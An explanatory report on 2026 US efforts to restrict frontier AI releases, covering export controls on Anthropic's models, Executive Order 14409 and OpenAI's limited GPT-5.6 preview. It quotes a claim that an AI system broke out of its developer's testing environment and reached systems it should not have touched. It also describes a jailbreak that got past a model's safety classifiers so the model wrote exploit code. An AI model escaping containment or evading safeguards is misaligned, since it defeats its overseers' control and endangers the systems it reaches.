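# Limiting which companies may release frontier AI models: United States proposals and legal mechanisms

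## What it means to limit the release of an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Until 2026, the American companies that train these models decided for themselves when to release them, in what form and to which customers. That year, the Trump administration used export controls against one company's models and asked another company to hold back a launch. Members of Congress drafted bills under which officials could test a model before release, block it, or make the developer wait for approval. The debate since then has been about how much control the government should have over releases and how that control would affect competition.

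The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, uses "frontier" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model stops qualifying once enough better ones exist. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China also work at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, probably belongs on the list, since it has signed both a federal testing agreement and a White House accord. A statute needs a more precise definition, which drafters usually base on training computation, revenue or spending.

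### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The present debate started with a company restricting its own product. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its skill at hacking. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

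Instead of launching the model publicly, Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that these organizations could repair their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Some of the partners also develop frontier models, so Anthropic was deciding on its own which competitors could use its best model early.

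*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reviewed the public evidence on whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, it merged about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute had also seen a jump in its own tests, mostly on simulated attacks with many steps, which it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

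The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had greatly increased their spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already run other AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

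If older models can already find most of these flaws, withholding a new model does little to keep the flaws hidden. But it does delay the point at which outsiders can cheaply turn them into working attacks. That is a real reason for restriction, though a narrower one than Anthropic suggested in its announcement. Epoch AI thought that wide access to this ability would force defenders to patch much faster.

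The announcement shifted the White House's position on AI regulation, which it had spent the previous year fighting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a possible executive order that would allow the release of new models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that President Trump signed in June was milder and nominally voluntary.

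### The public bodies involved

The Department of Commerce has had the largest role so far, because its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, is working with the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency on a classified test of models' hacking ability. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the June order gave CAISI no role in that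 work.

Congress could set a release rule by statute. By early December 2026, it had several bills before it but had passed none. Companies can challenge government action in federal court, where Anthropic was already in a separate dispute over the Defense Department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk".

On October 4, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force on AI. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

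### Where in a model's life the government can step in

A developer first trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Nobody outside the company has the model yet, so an official who halts training can still prevent its release and any later use, though the developer loses time and money. Few American proposals apply at this stage. One exception is the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares with two rival bills. The draft would let CAISI make companies keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them.

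The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses the model for its own work, such as programming or research. The government can order the company to stop without cutting off any outside customer's service, but officials first have to know that the model exists. A model can also cause harm before it is released. In a July 2026 statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week and reached systems it should never have touched. Switching off a model after such an incident does not repair the damage from the break-in.

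In a limited release, the developer gives a chosen group of outsiders access to the model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, describes Glasswing as a "differential access program", and OpenAI ran a similar one named Daybreak. The developer knows who has access and can end it the same day, but cannot take back what those users have already learned.

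When a model is generally released as a hosted service, anyone who accepts the terms can use it, but it runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. Access can still be withdrawn, as it was in June when the public lost Anthropic's newest models after the export-control order. Withdrawing access doesn't remove what users have already made with the model, such as a working exploit saved on a user's computer.

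Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the government can no longer recall the model, because anyone may have copied the files and can run them without the developer. Officials can still punish the developer or forbid the next publication. If a model seems dangerous, officials therefore have to intervene earlier when its weights are open than when it is hosted, and a rule that relies on shutting a model down after release works only for hosted models.

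### The instruments, from disclosure to prohibition

Disclosure rules are the mildest way to limit release. A developer must publish its plan for handling severe risks, and often report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to release a model. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow this approach, and CSIS found that stricter state proposals failed while these lighter ones became law. Disclosure rules reduce the number of competing companies by adding costs. Lawyers, safety staff and, in Illinois, a compulsory outside evaluation cost roughly the same for a developer that earns billions as for one that has only just crossed the coverage threshold. Legislators try to spare small companies by setting that threshold high. Representative Franklin, who supports the federal FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill focuses on "the handful of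 companies" with the most powerful models. A high threshold protects startups, but it also gives a growing company a reason to stay just below it. The bill's lowest threshold is a training run of more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Advance access goes a step further by giving the government the model a set number of days before others get it. Under the June order, a participating company can give officials up to 30 days of advance access, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Even a compulsory version may constrain developers very little. Commenting on a framework with mandatory CAISI testing, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that CAISI could not stop a release and that the developer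 could release the model anyway if the testers missed their deadline. The rule's strength would then depend on how many testers CAISI has.

The choice of who gets advance access can still give some companies an advantage over their competitors. The June order lets agencies help select the "trusted partners" who receive a model before the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to decide which companies got access at all. A bank or software firm chosen for early access has weeks to use a tool that its rivals lack, and a developer loses sales if its customers are not chosen.

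The other way is through unequal knowledge of the rules. The White House completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that big companies had read it, while open-source developers mostly had not. Developers who have not seen the framework will find it hard to prepare for the test.

A blocking order stops a release that would otherwise be lawful. The developer may go ahead unless an official or a court intervenes, so the government has to act and, under a well-drafted law, give reasons. Drafters tend to reserve such emergency powers for catastrophic risk. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single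 incident. Whoever holds the power has discretion over which companies it limits. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who blocks one company's model but allows a release by a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI similarly asks for a clearly defined procedure for pausing a model, so that the outcome does not depend on political whim.

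A licensing requirement bars a company from releasing a model until the government, or a body that it authorizes, approves the release. A delay in reviewing the application therefore has the same effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts. Months without revenue from a finished model may put a small company out of business, though large companies can withstand the wait. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system of this kind.

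ARI and the Center for American Progress both argue that the administration has already created a license in practice. The June order contains a clause ruling out any mandatory licensing, and a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases. But two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI said that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", in a statement quoted by the intelligence firm RANE. On the public record, this was a request that OpenAI agreed to. The real disagreement between the two sides is over whether a company could have refused without suffering for it.

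Prohibition is the strictest way to limit release, because a company cannot win permission by passing a test or adding safeguards. It usually applies to a kind of model or activity. Hashim and colleagues read the SAFE AI Act as allowing CAISI, in effect, to ban fully automated AI research, since the agency could require a set level of human oversight. Although a ban formally treats every company alike, it would also preserve the lead of whichever company had come closest to what it prohibits before it took effect.

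### No published list of permitted companies

As of December 6, 2026, no published bill, order or draft in this debate appears to name the companies that may release frontier models. The June action singled out Anthropic, but to restrict it.

The closest thing to a list of approved companies is the accord that Trump signed at the White House on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding". In early December the six companies accepted deadlines, starting with December 31 for hiring the auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs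 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Signing does not give a company permission to release anything, and the accord places no new limits on companies that did not sign. However, it raises the possibility of making its steps law later. The six signatories would then already have the required controls, auditors and committees, while a newcomer would have to set them up.

The August framework could still contain something unexpected. It was secret as of mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

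### Timeline, April to December 2026

- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing.
- May 5: Axios reports CAISI's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary advance access.
- June 4: Representatives Obernolte and Trahan publish a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act.
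- June 12: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- June 26: OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners only.
- July 8: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- July 22: The FRONTIER Act's text bears this date.
- July 23: Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.
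- Early August: The White House completes its testing framework and keeps it secret.
- September 14: Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft with blocking power.
- September 29: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- October 4: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- October 6: Anthropic moves Glasswing's members into a wider program with three tiers of access.
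- December 3: The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines.
- December 4: Hashim and colleagues report that week's arrival of the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act.

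## The export-control order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it for defensive security work. Many of the safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering requests that look like hacking. When they blocked a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*.

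Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing either model, and that night Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### The jailbreak and the order

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbroken model identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reviewers at the NSA also raised concerns, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

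The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar account from Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said in October that the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing. Anthropic did not mention a refusal in its statements of June 12 and June 30. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it believed the matter was a misunderstanding. If Sacks and Michael are right, the order was a last resort against a company that would not cooperate. Otherwise, Anthropic had very little chance to fix the problem before the order.

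Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license for access to either model by any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models online.

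Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the Commerce Department has not published a test that contradicts it.

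Commerce published very little. The June 12 letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on June 16. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. There appears to be no public version of that evaluation and no written standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes, so outsiders cannot judge Sacks's claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

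### How access returned

Anthropic and the government first talked online, and the company's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, according to ifeng Tech's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026). By then, security professionals were already objecting to the order. More than 120 security professionals and other technology workers signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift it and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

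On June 18, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what the order's factual basis was, what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted, and whether Commerce had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard. Two of the signers, Representatives Obernolte and Franklin, were working on or supporting the FRONTIER Act.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. For the next few days, Anthropic could give Mythos 5 only to organizations he named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access this way. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time",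 according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organizations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The word "approve" is notable because the government had ruled out mandatory licensing four weeks earlier.

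The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that the government's own researchers, at CAISI, tested the new safeguards and those in place when the government took the product off the market, and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with the testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, can afford these commitments, but a developer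 with fifty employees probably couldn't. Because the terms came out of a private negotiation, such a developer also has no way of knowing what Commerce would ask of it.

### How a rule about exports reached American users

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute for controlling "dual-use" products, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. To find out whether it needs a license, an exporter usually looks up its product on a published list and checks where the product is going and who will use it.

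BIS can also bypass the list by writing privately to a company to say that it needs a license for certain transactions. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, with no public notice or comment period. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as last year about sales to China. The letters typically concern particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) said that BIS writing to a single company was not new, but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

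According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 Act and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

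The order covered four kinds of transfer, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Cyber Security News: sending the model out of the United States, moving it between two foreign countries, transferring it within one foreign country, and releasing it to a "foreign person" inside the United States. Lawyers call the last kind a deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its California office, the regulations treat this as an export to India. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but someone on a temporary work visa does.

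Americans lost access to Fable 5 even though Lutnick never barred them from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users, and it risked a penalty for each foreign user it let in. Under the same order, a developer that checked passports could have kept serving its American customers. How much of a release such an order can stop therefore depends on how the company signs up its users. If developers start checking nationality to protect themselves, the next such order will do much less to keep a model from a criminal in Ohio, while still keeping it from a hospital in Toronto that wants to find the holes in its own network.

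### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Commerce's legal case depends on what it thinks Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees and not to its customers, who never receive the weights, and it might deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

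Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not treat their answers as the export, although that was also possible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer containing attack code might qualify. Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build.

That leaves access to the model as a possible export, and the government's own past positions weigh against treating it as one. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that merely potential access to technology is not a "release". A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*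 therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release.

Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the answers it gives to their questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source. The comparison is reasonable, though distillation may well be easier than recovering source code. Still, distillation takes a huge number of queries, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use much more easily than a ban on a foreigner asking a single question.

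The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over a network. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a bill just to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

The order's worldwide reach is a separate problem. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied his order to all foreigners, including Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for basing a license requirement for every foreigner on that worry.

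The interim-control provision is better suited to a worldwide order because it is not tied to particular countries. But the four House members noted that the Act requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter. Commerce therefore seems to need the military-intelligence rule to act quickly and the interim-control provision to cover all countries, and a court might find that neither is enough to support the order.

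Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", but he wrote before the letter's release revealed how oddly the two provisions fit together. Now that the text is public, the case for the order looks weaker, particularly on access.

### Why such an order is hard to contest

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a company ask a judge to throw out an arbitrary or poorly reasoned decision and requires the agency to hand over the record it relied on. The Export Control Reform Act exempts functions carried out under it from most of these requirements, including the sections on judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). So Anthropic could not have gone to court simply to argue that the jailbreak was trivial and that Commerce had overreacted.

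A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution, or that the agency acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave it. Courts hear the second kind of claim even without the Administrative Procedure Act, but it is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass. An order that merely rests on a doubtful reading of the statute might well survive.

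Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada, was an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company also raised a free-speech objection like those raised in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

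The government lifted the controls a week later and could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide. It made a similar argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas about computer files for 3-D printed guns. Officials asked the court to dismiss the claims because the agency no longer regulated the export of those files. Legion can reasonably respond that Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and that courts are wary of defendants who stop the disputed conduct just long enough to end a lawsuit. As of early December, no ruling on the merits appears to have been reported.

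A company that receives such a letter also has strong reasons not to fight it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Anthropic got its product back in 18 days by negotiating, while a lawsuit could have taken months or years. If other companies choose to negotiate for the same reasons, Commerce could issue such letters repeatedly without a court ever deciding whether it has the power to do so.

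Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows that ordinary court review can overturn a government action against an AI company. In February and March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government had to submit its administrative record, which the judge called "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In late August she struck the designation down as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An appeals panel in Washington had earlier declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, so the courts were divided even in this dispute.

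Anthropic might have been able to bring a similar retaliation claim against the export order. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills. But the original complaint came from Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success, and Commerce dropped the controls fairly quickly once Anthropic cooperated. Both the source of the complaint and the quick reversal suggest that the order was not purely retaliatory.

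### Whether the power fits the purpose

If officials learn that a model already on sale can help people break into hospitals and power grids, export controls let them act the same day. CAISI can test the model but has no authority to restrict it, as Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes, and Congress would need months at best. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case for using export controls to stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits later. The Center for American Progress, one of the harshest critics of the administration's approach, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

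This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but a much weaker one that Congress created it in 2018. The Center for American Progress says that Trump took control of releases without explicit statutory authority, and the text of the Act mostly supports this. The Act is about exports, and it would be odd for Congress to merely imply a general power to stop an American company from serving Americans. Commerce can reply that it never claimed such a power and that Anthropic chose to cut off its American customers. That is formally true, but Commerce demanded immediate compliance from a service with no nationality checks, so a complete shutdown was easy to foresee.

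The export-control order was also poorly suited to improving safety. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model could already do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, and an American export rule cannot keep a Chinese model from China. The government seems to have wanted a better filter. An order that included the evidence and set a deadline for fixing the filter might have achieved that without cutting off the defenders who were using these models to repair their own systems. But no statute clearly lets Commerce issue such an order either, which is the strongest point in the administration's favor.

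Officials have since begun to describe the power as more than an emergency measure. Kessler told Congress that any developer tempted to ignore the process in the June executive order now knows that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting its models. When interviewers asked Michael in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. An emergency power should depend on how dangerous a model is, but used this way it depends at least partly on how cooperative the developer has been.

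Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. The Congressional Research Service warned in a July report that limiting Anthropic's ability to develop frontier models could reduce competition. It added that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI, according to MeriTalk (2026).

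### Other powers the executive already has

Commerce could put frontier models on its published control list. The Biden administration did this for some model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items, once BIS has identified which technical features are of concern. Every developer could then read the same criteria. Listing the weights could stop a company from sending them abroad, but would not settle whether it may serve foreign users from its own computers. Published open weights would be harder to control this way, because the regulations generally do not cover published material.

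The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to fill government orders before others. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A 2018 law renewed the Act's main powers only until September 30, 2025, so using them now depends on a later extension by Congress.

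Even with an extension, the Act would be much better suited to getting a model for the government than to stopping its release to the public. A president might claim so much of a developer's computing power for government work that too little remained for the public. But the president can't use the Act's allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense. It is hard to call a model scarce when the developer can run more copies by using more chips.

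The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is in force and is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury uses the Act to ban some cloud services for Russia, so it deals with remote access more directly than the export rules do. A president could probably use it to bar a named country or company from using a hosted model. Stopping a release to Americans would be far harder, because the Act is aimed at foreign dealings. The Act also exempts "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment, and Legion has argued that this exemption covers a model's answers.

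Commerce's rules on foreign technology in American supply chains, which stem from a 2019 executive order, are also in force. They let the department review, restrict or ban technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. BIS has been slow to use these powers elsewhere. By July it had not acted on an October 2025 letter from four committee chairmen listing high-risk sectors for it to examine. The rules cover technology coming into the country, so Commerce cannot use them to control a release by Anthropic or OpenAI. It could, however, use them to keep a Chinese developer's service out of the American market, which would leave American companies with fewer competitors at home.

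## Executive Order 14409, the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 and the list of trusted partners

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The Federal Register published it on June 5. The order relies on developers' cooperation, asking them to let the government test their most capable models for hacking ability before any other outsider gets them.

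Trump had put off signing a stricter version in May. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), that version allowed 90 days for a voluntary review, and the final one allows 30. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes the 90-day review as mandatory. If that is right, the final order also made the review voluntary, a much bigger gain for the industry than the shorter wait.

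### What the order provides

Most of the order concerns computer security in general. It gives agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's networks. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate their search for software flaws and distribute patches.

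Section 3 of the order, which deals with release, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. Because hacking ability is the only criterion, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

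The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the trusted partners who receive the model next.

The 30 days in the order come before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the period the same way, but press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public gets it, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

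Clause 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. White House officials cite this clause as proof that companies need no permission, but it means only that section 3 does not create a power to require it. Agencies can still use powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The action against Anthropic on June 12 therefore did not violate the order, although it fitted the order's tone badly. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt coerced could not sue on the basis of clause 3(c).

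Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each called the order an important step, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was presumably referring to President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on returning to office.

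### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next models ready in late June, more than a month before the framework was due. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. The company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch.

On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that only a small group of partners would get the models at first, at the federal government's request, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

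The preview began on June 26. Altman posted that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from customers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described the participants as around 20 government-approved organizations. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the participants were.

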